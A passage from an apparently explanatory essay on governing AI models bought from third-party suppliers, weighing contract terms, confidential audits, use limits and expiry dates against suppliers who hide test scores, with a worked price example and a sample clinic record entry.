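**Contract terms** could require a supplier to answer certain questions, report changes and keep records for a fixed period. The terms should cover false claims of ignorance as well as false answers, or they will encourage the evasion that Khalmetski and colleagues found. C could negotiate such terms with a company it pays to host the model, but it has much less chance with A, which gives its model away and may not know that C uses it.

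**Confidential disclosure to an auditor** protects B's secrets and could help an honest supplier prove that it has no information. In the example of the ten suppliers, an auditor could inspect everyone's records and certify the five that never ran a test. Clinics could then pay those five the full €3,000, and the suppliers with bad scores could no longer hide among them.

However, the auditor would also remove a reason to run tests. Without an audit, a supplier that tests its model can publish a score of 3 or more and hide a lower one. If all five scores are equally likely, it can expect a price of about €3,430, compared with €2,570 for a supplier that doesn't test. With an audit, a tested model would bring €3,000 on average, the same as a certified untested one. The supplier would then save money by not testing, so an auditor who checks only whether a company is honest about what it knows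 could discourage it from testing.

Limits on use can correct this. If clinics allowed untested models only for tasks where the models were worth €1,500, a supplier would again gain by testing if the test cost less than €1,500. This limit would hurt small suppliers that cannot afford a test, so a group of clinics might do better to share the cost than to exclude them.

An expiry date prevents a temporary gap from becoming permanent. Renewing it should require C to ask again or find other evidence, because otherwise C could just change the date each year. An expiry date on the clinic's permission gives C a stronger reason to act than one on the label, because C loses something if it does nothing. The clinic should choose a date by which C could reasonably have new information, and add events that would end the permission sooner.

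C and a clinic could combine several of these proposals in one entry:

> On 17 November 2026, B refused to name the generator of its synthetic data. C will ask again by 17 May 2027, or within a week if B releases a new version. C will also offer to let an independent auditor see the answer in confidence. Until the clinic agrees the gap is resolved, the assistant may give doses only from the approved list. Permission to use the assistant for dose questions ends on 31 May 2027 unless the clinic reviews the evidence and renews it in writing.
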